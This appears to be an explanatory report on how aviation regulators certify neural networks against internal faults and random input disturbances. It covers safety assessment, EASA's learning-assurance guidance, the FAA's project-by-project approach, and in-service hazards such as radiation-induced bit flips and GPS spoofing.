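# Certifying neural networks for aircraft against internal faults and random input disturbances

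## How aircraft certification deals with faults and errors

Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, a government authority has to find that the design meets published safety rules. This authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Much of their work concerns systems, meaning the sensors, computers, wiring and actuators that carry out functions such as steering, braking and navigation. Regulators assume that some of these parts will break in service and that some of their designers will make mistakes. They ask for failure rates to address breakages and a disciplined development process to address design mistakes. Neither approach is well suited to a neural network that gives a wrong answer because of dirt on a camera.

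A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers run it on examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match, so no one writes out the network's behaviour as rules. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, write such a network as N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which means that n numbers go in and m numbers come out. For a camera that looks for the runway, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel and the outputs one score each for "runway", "taxiway" and "neither", with the highest-scoring label taken as the answer. A last step usually scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and engineers commonly treat the result as a confidence, so that 0.8 for "runway" means 80% sure. But a wrong label can also score 0.8. A confident error is more dangerous than a hesitant one, because a low score can trigger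 a warning to the crew.

Once engineers have frozen the weights, the network is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output.

### From functions to failure conditions

Section 25.1309 of the US regulations and its European counterpart, CS 25.1309, govern systems on large aeroplanes. The current US text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2024 and follows, with some differences, changes EASA had made by January 2020. The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and EASA's equivalent, AMC 25.1309, describe a method for meeting the requirements. Applicants may propose a different method if they can convince the authority to accept it.

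Industry standards provide the detail. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4754B on developing aircraft and their systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. RTCA, a standards body for aviation electronics, publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how the four fit together. Engineers specify the aircraft's functions and allocate them to systems under ARP4754B, while using ARP4761A to assess how severe each malfunction would be. They then assign the resulting requirements to individual pieces of software and hardware, which are covered by DO-178C and DO-254 respectively.

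Aircraft certification defines "failure" and "error" more strictly than everyday usage does. A failure is an occurrence that prevents a part from working as intended, whether the part stops working entirely or does the wrong thing. An error is a mistake by the flight crew, maintenance staff or a developer, and a development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA notes that errors may cause failures but does not count them as failures. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft or its occupants.

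The assessment begins with failure conditions and works down to their causes. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what would happen if each aircraft function were lost or went wrong. They do this early and largely ignore how the function will work inside, so a neural network causes no special difficulty at this stage. The FAA observes that software that predicts windshear may be very complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

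Luettig and colleagues carried out such an assessment for a small network-based function. Their system, ADIMA, identifies a device attached to a shared aircraft computer from the way its voltage varies with current, and it serves both cabin lights and emergency lights. Misidentification turns out to have very unequal effects:

- If ADIMA confuses two colours of LED, the cabin looks odd and safety does not suffer.
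- If it classes a healthy lamp as broken, mechanics replace the lamp early, a minor condition.
- If it classes a broken lamp as healthy, the lamp stays dark while the system relies on it, which is major.
- If it takes some other device for a lamp and drives it accordingly, the device may catch fire, which is catastrophic.

The safety assessment requires the frequency of each kind of mistake the network makes, and a single accuracy figure would not separate them.

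### Severity classes and what they permit

The FAA uses five severity classes and lowers the acceptable failure probability, p*, as the effect gets worse. The table lists each class with its p* and its development assurance level (DAL), a grade for the rigour of development that the sub-section on development errors explains. It also shows how many times a year one failure condition would occur, if it occurred exactly at the limit, in an example fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year (1.5 × 10⁷ flight hours in total).

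| Class | Typical effect | p* per flight hour, on the order of | Events a year in the example fleet | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 0.015 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew may not cope; a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 150 | C |
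| Minor | Slight rise in workload, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | 15,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the example fleet would experience a given catastrophic condition about once in 67 years. But an airliner has many such conditions. If it had a hundred, all at the limit, the fleet would average 1.5 catastrophes a year.

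The FAA traces the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from aircraft systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ each. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the target differently: 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours, so with a hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet is about one.

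The example fleet flies 4.5 × 10⁸ hours in 30 years, so a condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has a 36% chance of occurring at least once in that time. The verbal definition of "extremely improbable" is stricter, since it covers only conditions that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. Rushby points out that newer types fly in far greater numbers than the derivation of 10⁻⁹ assumed and have a better safety record. The FAA has kept the figures because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. It treats them as aids to engineering judgement, says they are not accident-rate goals, and will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the condition can happen.

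The probability of a failure condition is normally averaged per flight hour, by dividing its chance of occurring on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. An applicant could therefore make a network that helps with landing look safer by spreading its risk over a long cruise in which nobody uses it. To prevent this, the FAA applies the limit per flight to conditions that matter only in one phase of flight, so a catastrophic landing error must stay on the order of 10⁻⁹ per landing, regardless of the flight's length.

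### A small fault tree

To show that a design meets its target, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities approximately add.

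Suppose the hazard assessment classes "the autopilot follows a false altitude without warning" as catastrophic, and the average flight lasts 2.5 hours. The rates in this example are invented, but similar in size to those in the FAA's worked example. The condition can arise in two ways, each requiring two events.

| Path | One event | Other event | Product, per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad computer, dead monitor | Altitude computer malfunctions: 10⁻⁶ per hour × 2.5 h = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Monitor has already failed unnoticed: 10⁻⁶ per hour × 500 h = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
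| Both sensors wrong together | Left sensor fails: 10⁻⁵ per hour × 2.5 h = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Right sensor fails: 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Mechanics test the monitor only every 500 hours, so its exposure is 500 hours and a silent failure can persist through many flights. Adding the two paths gives 1.875 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit. If the airline tested the monitor every 1,000 hours, the total would rise to 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. That could still pass, since the FAA allows "on the order of" to cover a factor of three at this end of the scale.

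The engineers in this example multiplied failure rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour for individual parts, which experience with many copies of a part can support. They did not need to observe anything as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the parts fail independently. If both sensors share a connector that corrupts the two signals together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total rises to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the budget.

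Improving the connector would not make the design acceptable either. The FAA does not normally allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is, and it treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Engineers therefore spend much of a safety assessment looking for common-cause failures, in which one event disables channels that were supposed to back each other up. Obvious candidates are shared power supplies, shared sensors, and mistakes in a shared design.

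### Random failures and development errors

Every event in the example tree is a random hardware failure, a physical breakdown that occurs by chance. The altitude computer also runs software, which may contain a mistake, such as a sign error that matters only at airfields below sea level. Software does not wear out. Every copy in the fleet carries the same mistake, which appears whenever its triggering conditions occur, so it is unclear what probability the tree should assign to it.

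There is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools. Engineers can test a simple device in every state it can take, but they can't do this for a complex one. For complex devices, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

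The severity class determines how much of this work a function needs. Software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophic condition gets level A, and software whose malfunction would not affect safety gets level E, the lowest. DO-178C turns the levels into objectives, such as reviewing requirements, tracing each one to code and tests, and controlling every change. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. People other than the original developers must check 33 of them at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

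DO-178C assigns software no failure probability. The 10⁻⁹ that summaries of the standard often print in the row for level A is the limit on the probability of the failure condition, which the system as a whole has to meet. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) includes a heading for software reliability models, but places it among the alternative methods, beside exhaustive input testing.

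Failure conditions have tolerable rates, but the software objectives all concern correctness, with more objectives at higher levels. From level B to level A, the tolerable rate falls a hundredfold, while developers meet two more objectives and carry out twelve more independent checks, by Rapita's count. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should produce a lower failure rate, which Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, calls a conundrum.

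The explanation that Rushby favours goes back to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, researchers in software reliability. Call a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. No assessor would swear that a level A program is perfect, but an assessor may think it possibly perfect, and more probably so than a level B program. Failure then requires two things to be true:

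P(failure) = P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect)

If an assessor puts the chance that a program is imperfect at 1 in 1,000, and thinks an imperfect program would fail once in 10,000 uses, the estimated probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ per use. More assurance work lowers the chance of imperfection. This gives a rationale for the assurance levels, although the probabilities are degrees of belief and no regulator asks for them. EASA proposed adding confidence in development assurance to AMC 25.1309 as a "safety objective", but some stakeholders found the idea controversial and the agency withdrew the text.

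The practical argument for the process has been its safety record. Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He also credited the industry's habit of learning from accidents and its slow pace of change, so the record alone does not show that DO-178B, the standard at the time, was effective. He was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. It took both the false reading and a flawed design to cause the crashes.

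### Where a trained network fits badly

Suppose a neural network replaces the altitude computer in the example and estimates height from camera images. Its processor can break at some rate, like any other. But the network could also give a height that is wrong by 200 feet when its processor is working but the camera lens is scratched.

A neural network can make a mistake even when nothing in it has broken. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs of trained models are "neither random nor unpredictable". Under the FAA's definitions, such a mistake therefore fits most naturally among development errors, because the weights are wrong for that input in every copy of the network.

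The usual remedies for development errors work much less well for neural networks, for reasons described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier. Engineers don't write a requirement for each pattern of pixels, because the intended behaviour emerges from the training data, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a particular requirement. Coverage testing works least well. For ordinary level A software, testers must show that tests derived from the requirements have thoroughly exercised the program's decisions, which exposes vague requirements and unreachable code. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage while giving the tester almost no useful information. Such difficulties help explain why EASA will at first exclude trained networks from items at levels A and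 B.

Possible perfection does not help either. A level A program may be free of dangerous mistakes, but developers of an image network usually know that theirs is not, because it gets some answers wrong on a test set. The first factor in the formula is then 1 or close to it, so the result depends almost entirely on the second, which is how often an imperfect network fails in use.

In principle, the answer to that question is a rate. Which image reaches the network on a given approach is partly a matter of chance, because scratches, sensor noise and corrupted data links come and go. If a certain share of disturbed images produces a wrong height, then wrong heights occur at some average frequency per flight hour. The sign error below sea level also has a frequency, set by how often aircraft fly to such airfields, so the difference between networks and ordinary programs is one of degree. Still,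 an engineer who finds the sign error can correct it and test the correction. Developers can retrain a network, but they have no comparable way to locate the remaining errors one by one and remove them.

The existing rules limit how far an applicant can rely on a condition being rare. The FAA usually requires the analysis to assign a probability of 1 to a condition that the aeroplane is designed to handle, such as landing in very low visibility. Its circular also lists accepted probabilities for other circumstances, such as 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing, with a newer estimate of 3 × 10⁻³. The list has no entry for a scratched lens or a noisy image sensor. An applicant who wanted to use a probability below 1 for such a disturbance would have to justify it with statistically valid data or service experience, and show that the disturbance is independent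 of any other failure in the calculation.

Some researchers therefore treat an error under random disturbance as an "internal malfunction" of the network. They propose to estimate its probability and account for it in the safety analysis, much as manufacturers use an engine's mean time between failures to justify the safety of the whole engine system. Levy and Katz, who are among these researchers, devised a sampling method for making the estimate.

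Comparing neural networks with engines is helpful up to a point. Aircraft fly safely even though engines fail, and the FAA's 2024 rule requires powerplant installations to comply with section 25.1309. But the probability targets do not apply to some of the worst engine failures. The FAA's circular specifies that separate design and engine rules cover a rotor that bursts and throws fragments out of its casing. The crew also notices at once when an engine stops, whereas a wrong height given with high confidence looks exactly like a right one. Much of a twin-engine aeroplane's safety comes from the second engine, which will usually keep running when the first one stops, but a second copy of the same network, fed by the same scratched camera, gives the same wrong height.

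## What regulators ask of a neural network

EASA and the FAA both accept that a trained network will sometimes be wrong. They want to know how often it will be wrong and how the rest of the aircraft handles its errors. EASA has set out its expectations in general guidance, while the FAA has developed its own largely through individual projects.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) is the fullest statement of what regulators ask of a neural network. EASA lists objectives for applicants and, where it can, gives an "anticipated means of compliance" for each, which is a method it expects to accept. The paper is not law. Until formal rules arrive, EASA applies the objectives through special conditions and certification review items, which record what one applicant must show for one design.

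The levels in the title describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it informs or advises a person, who makes every decision. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions, but the person can override it at any time. A network that shows the pilot an estimated height is Level 1, and one that lands the aeroplane while the pilot watches and is ready to take over is Level 2. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3, where the person supervises remotely or not at all.

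EASA keeps the existing safety assessment and adds steps to it. Engineers still begin with the functional hazard assessment and have to meet the target for each failure condition. The system must be at least as safe as a conventional one that does the same job. Engineers don't assign a failure probability to ordinary software, but for a trained network EASA wants performance metrics from which they can estimate one for each safety-relevant failure mode.

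### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA extends development assurance to the learning process and calls the result learning assurance. The trained network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". A network generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data its developers used. It is robust if it keeps working in noisy or unusual conditions.

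The work applies to an "AI/ML constituent", or learned component, meaning the network and the conventional software or hardware that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For the height network, the conventional software could include a routine that crops the camera image and another that rejects impossible heights.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In the first half of the W, engineers define what the component must do, gather and check the data, train the network and verify it. In the second half, they convert the trained network into the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft, and verify that too.

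The second check matters because training is usually done on powerful computers with software unsuited to an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that moving the network to a small onboard computer can subtly change its behaviour, so applicants must show that the conversion has not made it worse. If a manufacturer later changes the onboard computer, it must work out which earlier evidence still holds. An applicant who wants credit for the training process itself must also qualify the training tools. EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen inference model.

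Since nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, EASA instead asks that developers be able to trace each version of the network back through its training runs to the data. They must also show that the data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For the height network, the ODD might specify runway types, distances, light levels and weather.

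The objectives on performance and robustness most closely address random disturbances. Applicants choose suitable metrics and test the network on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also put a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues include two further properties under robustness. The first, usually called stability, is that small changes to the input, such as sensor noise, should not disrupt the output. The second is that the network should cope with adverse or abnormal situations. Applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and EASA is exploring mathematical proofs and runtime monitors as further evidence.

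EASA asks for technical explanations that help engineers and investigators find faults, and simpler ones that help the crew use the network's output. It doesn't assume that anyone can fully explain how a network reaches its answers. If the network is too opaque to meet all the objectives on assurance and human factors, the applicant may need to add protection, such as a change to the system's architecture. This protection cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

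### Where a scratched lens belongs

EASA asks applicants to list the sources of uncertainty that affect the learned component and sort them into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example because the training data include too few examples from part of the ODD or because the developers defined the ODD badly. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, collection errors and inconsistent labels. More training data of the right kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty remains however much data the developers collect.

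Learning assurance is meant to address epistemic uncertainty. Applicants must reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practicable, assess its effects on the whole system and, if the assessment is quantitative, account for it without compromising safety. EASA notes that this caution is not new, because failure rates for ordinary parts are often imprecise too.

Separate guidance covers inputs outside the ODD, which can result from a failed sensor or a change in operating conditions. EASA expects that the applicant will need a monitor to detect such inputs and a function to keep the component's behaviour acceptable when they occur. If an input is also outside the operational domain of the whole system, the system cannot do its job, and the crew needs an alert and a procedure to follow.

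Such inputs may be easy to detect when a network takes in only a handful of numbers, because a range check will catch many of them. Detection is much harder with images, because every pixel of a picture taken through a dirty lens can have an ordinary brightness. EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a function that tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. EASA has studied such discriminators with the Swiss company Daedalean.

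A scratched lens could come under any of these headings, depending largely on how the developers define the ODD. If they include scratched lenses and collect plenty of examples, the resulting errors count towards the network's measured error rate. If they include them but have few examples, the uncertainty is epistemic and they need more data. If they exclude them, the measured error rate would improve, but a monitor would have to detect the scratches that matter, and the safety assessment would have to account for any it missed.

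### From a test score to a failure probability

EASA gives a nine-step example of how to turn a performance metric into a probability for the safety assessment. Suppose a network estimates height from camera images shortly before landing, and the hazard assessment classes an unnoticed error of more than 50 feet as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per landing. With invented numbers, the steps would go as follows.

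1. Engineers describe the inputs and outputs of the network and the conventional processing around it. The network turns one image into one height, and ordinary software accepts the result only if three successive images agree.
2. They list the failure modes. The most important is a height that is wrong by more than 50 feet.
3. They choose a metric and set provisional thresholds for it. A natural metric is the share of images that produce such an error.
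4. They translate the metric into a probability. If 1 in 1,000 images in the development data gives a wrong height, the estimate is 10⁻³ per image.
5. They put a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the development data and the error on new data, and set a margin to cover it. Suppose that the bound is also 10⁻³.
6. They repeat the translation with the margin included, which gives 2 × 10⁻³ per image.
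7. They work out how later processing changes the figure. If the errors in the three images were independent, all three would be wrong with a probability of (2 × 10⁻³)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.
8. They study where the errors cluster, perhaps in low sun, and restrict the network's use there or change the design.
9. They derive safety requirements from the results.

In EASA's notation, steps 4 to 6 estimate the out-of-sample error, E_out, from the in-sample error, E_in, and the generalisation gap:

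E_out ≤ E_in + generalisation gap

If the bound on the gap is so loose that the margin is too large to be practical, engineers can constrain the training further to tighten it, or redesign the system to rely less on the network.

The result after step 7 is more than a thousand times better than the limit, but it depends on the three errors being independent. A scratch on the lens spoils all three images. If one wrong image in ten has such a cause, all three images are wrong on about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of landings, which is twenty times the limit. EASA similarly warns that applicants who duplicate functions to improve reliability should check that the errors of the supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

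There is also a small chance that the bound in step 5 does not hold for the developers' data set, because it is guaranteed only for almost all the data sets they might have drawn. Even when it holds, it limits only the average error over all inputs. If 1% of images show snow and the network gets 10% of those wrong, snow alone contributes 10⁻³ to the average, half of the total allowed for in step 6. An aeroplane that spent the winter flying to snowy airfields would have a far higher error rate than the average. The search for clusters in step 8 is meant to catch such cases, but the developers need enough pictures of snow to notice the problem.

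EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "is challenging" and needs further investigation, and it does not present the nine steps as a settled method. One difficulty, as the example shows, is that a share of test images can be taken as a share of landings only if the test set contains scratches, snow and low sun in the proportions that aircraft meet in service. Developers may have good data on the weather but hardly any on the condition of lenses.

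EASA therefore asks applicants to keep checking after approval. Applicants must decide in advance which data to record and what thresholds would show that a design assumption no longer holds. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service, so if a fleet's lenses scratch more often than expected, the new analysis should eventually show it. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per landing, though, a small fleet could fly for a long time before its first failure.

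### The limit on criticality

For now, EASA's Issue 02 excludes applications in which the learned component contains items at DAL A or B. EASA cites limited operating experience with the guidance and the lack of accepted means of compliance for some demanding objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which a model trains on examples without known answers, EASA will initially accept only DAL D items, because methods such as generalisation bounds are even less mature.

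Every item inside a learned component must also keep the component's full assurance level. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that an applicant cannot lower the level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

Level C normally applies to major failure conditions. Their target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour is much closer than 10⁻⁹ to what testing could plausibly support. The limit rules out a network that could, by itself, make the autopilot fly into the ground by giving a wrong height.

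### European rules and the joint standard

EASA is turning its guidance into rules through task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, drawn up in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for Level 1 and 2 systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference cover areas including air traffic management, crew licensing and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

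Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by 10 September EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). Adding Level 3 covers systems with more authority, but it does not by itself admit more safety-critical functions, because a system's authority does not determine how critical it is.

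EASA's announcement of Issue 03 and its summary of the NPA do not mention whether levels A and B remain excluded. Issue 03 does appear to relax a related restriction. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, EASA proposes that one of its boards could lower the required assurance level by one step for systems with a "net safety benefit", meaning those that make operations safer overall. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. If levels A and B remain excluded and the reduction applies to level B functions, some of them could become eligible at level C. The reduction would not change the network's error rate, so the case for it would depend on the accidents the network prevents.

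The detailed engineering standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). In August 2025 the committee told the FAA that it was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists three supporting reports for mid-2027.

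The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For aircraft, the committee has set the same ceiling as EASA, level C. On the separate scales for air traffic systems, its 2025 draft allowed one level beyond the limit in Issue 02.

That draft also takes a position on whether a network's errors are failures or design mistakes. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It treats the supporting hardware, including sensors, memory and data links, as hardware that fails at random. This works well when a camera stops sending images, because the camera has a failure rate and the network is not at fault. It works less well when the camera sends slightly noisy images and the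 network gets some of them wrong, because the noise may be random but whether it leads to a wrong height depends on the network's weights.

The same presentation describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. "Correct" must therefore mean that the network errs no more often than its requirements allow. An engineer could still add the remaining errors to a fault tree, but would need to know how often they occur with the aircraft's own sensors after some years of wear.

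### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA started later, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but not detailed certification rules. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) traces the work to a 2022 advisory committee recommendation. Under the roadmap, applicants should stay within existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and the first approvals will cover only learned AI.

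When the existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an issue paper, a document written for one project. In an early example, Collins Aerospace, the employer of one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, wanted to use a compact neural network instead of a slower conventional algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, the data and the training. The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved.

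Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a level D function, in which the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The project shows that a network can get through the existing procedure. It provides little evidence about failure probabilities, because level D corresponds to minor failure conditions, for which the FAA requires no probability calculation.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

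- **Precision:** how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones in the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** what the network does inside its ODD, and what it does outside.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the network is in use.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
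- **Data completeness:** whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs.

If a network uses images from a noisy camera, the applicant needs evidence on both its expected error and its sensitivity, because a network can have a low expected error on clean images and still be highly sensitive to noise.

The argument for working within existing rules is that a false altitude is equally dangerous whether it comes from a network or from ordinary code. Ford, an industry speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, argues that assurance doesn't need to be reinvented, because engineers verify each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety". Real projects also let regulators learn which evidence is informative before they write it into a rule. EASA concedes that current technology may not meet some of the objectives in its concept paper.

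But the argument applies more to the safety targets and the approval procedure than to the evidence. The FAA's page on machine learning, *Technical Discipline*, states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In practice, the FAA keeps the old procedure and asks for new kinds of evidence within it.

Case-by-case agreements also leave the next applicant with little to build on. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA, as a step towards general policy, expected to issue a statement in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early. On 28 September 2026, the FAA had no draft aircraft-certification policy on any subject open for comment. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the FAA to plan for stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly cover, though it does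 not single out AI.

EASA's general objectives give manufacturers earlier notice and apply to everyone. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the NPA as a set of new, technology-independent requirements rather than an adaptation of existing regulations. But EASA risks setting objectives before anyone knows how to meet them, as may have happened with the bounds on generalisation.

The two approaches overlap. EASA also uses project-specific conditions while its rules are unfinished, and the FAA also wants industry standards. Neither has relaxed its demands on the grounds that a network is only part of a system. Their clearest technical disagreement is over the joint standard. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for the European rules, and it insists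 that the standard must also serve air traffic management. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the authorities do not agree on a common process, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice, at a cost that could keep it out of aircraft.

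## What disturbs aircraft computers and sensors over years of service

How often a network produces wrong outputs in service depends partly on how often something disturbs its inputs or the computer it runs on. Airlines have decades of experience with such disturbances, nearly all of it with conventional systems. None of the three incidents below involved a neural network, but a network on an airliner would take its inputs from similar sensors and run on similar hardware.

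Events that are rare for one aircraft are routine across a large fleet. If a disturbance occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 30 years has about a one-in-five chance of encountering it, and a 3,000-hour flight-test programme has a 3% chance. In the example fleet, which flies 15 million hours a year, it occurs about 150 times a year, or once every two and a half days.

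### Accidental and deliberate disturbances

Levy and Katz study chance disturbances instead of attacks. They argue that because aircraft systems operate in large numbers for many years, they are more likely to receive randomly perturbed inputs than inputs crafted by an adversary.

Fleet size alone can't establish this, because a larger fleet encounters more random disturbances and more crafted inputs. The argument also depends on crafted inputs being rare per flight hour. That is plausible for an attack on one particular network, since the attacker has to find a pattern that fools it and then get that pattern in front of a moving camera. But a low rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can choose the worst moment, and a pattern that fools one copy of a network will probably fool every copy in the fleet.

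Interference with satellite navigation is a harder case for the argument. Jamming drowns out the weak signals from GPS satellites with radio noise, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces those signals with fake ones, so the receiver may report a false position or time without any sign of a fault. Airline crews have regularly encountered both in recent years, especially near conflict zones in eastern Europe and the Middle East. On those routes, deliberate interference is far more common than once in 100,000 flight hours.

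Jamming is deliberate, but it is usually meant to stop drones and missiles, not airliners, and nobody has tuned it to fool a particular network. Levy and Katz's claim holds if "crafted" means tuned in this way, but not if it means caused by people, because human-caused disturbances are not rare.

Spoofing would affect a network that uses GPS data by chance, depending on the route and the day, so an applicant could in principle estimate its rate. But a spoofed position can be many kilometres wrong, whereas Levy and Katz's method applies small random changes to each input value. Spoofing can also cause a common-cause failure, since it affects every GPS receiver on the aircraft at once, as well as those on nearby aircraft.

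### Types of disturbance and how often they occur

**Particle upsets** are the best measured of these disturbances. Cosmic rays and particles from the Sun produce showers of neutrons high in the atmosphere, and a neutron that strikes a chip can change stored or processed bits, which engineers call a single-event upset. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, lists results from several decades of flights. In a 1996 experiment by the aircraft maker Saab, four megabits of memory had one upset every 200 flight hours, and 2% of upsets changed more than one bit. One autopilot developed faults every 200 flight hours, in a pattern that varied with altitude and latitude as cosmic radiation does, and its makers changed the design.

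At Saab's rate, the example fleet would have 75,000 upsets a year if each aircraft carried four megabits of such memory. A network with 100 megabytes of weights needs 200 times as much, so each aircraft carrying one would have about one upset every flight hour. Memory chips have changed greatly since 1996, and error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, so this calculation only indicates the scale. Only experiments can show how the remaining flips affect a network's outputs.

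Upsets also come in bursts during radiation storms. Dyer and Ryden's group at the Surrey Space Centre has proposed a five-step scale for these storms. At cruising altitude, a moderate storm, expected about once in three years, would cause 42 upsets per gigabyte per hour, and an extreme one, expected once in 50 to 70 years, would cause 4,176. EASA guidance quoted by Dyer and colleagues covers only normal radiation levels, because EASA expects operators to have some warning of solar storms and to be able to avoid high latitudes. On 11 November 2025, the largest such storm in 20 years rose very quickly and delivered most of its radiation in the first two hours. The warning centres that work for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, issued no radiation advisory.

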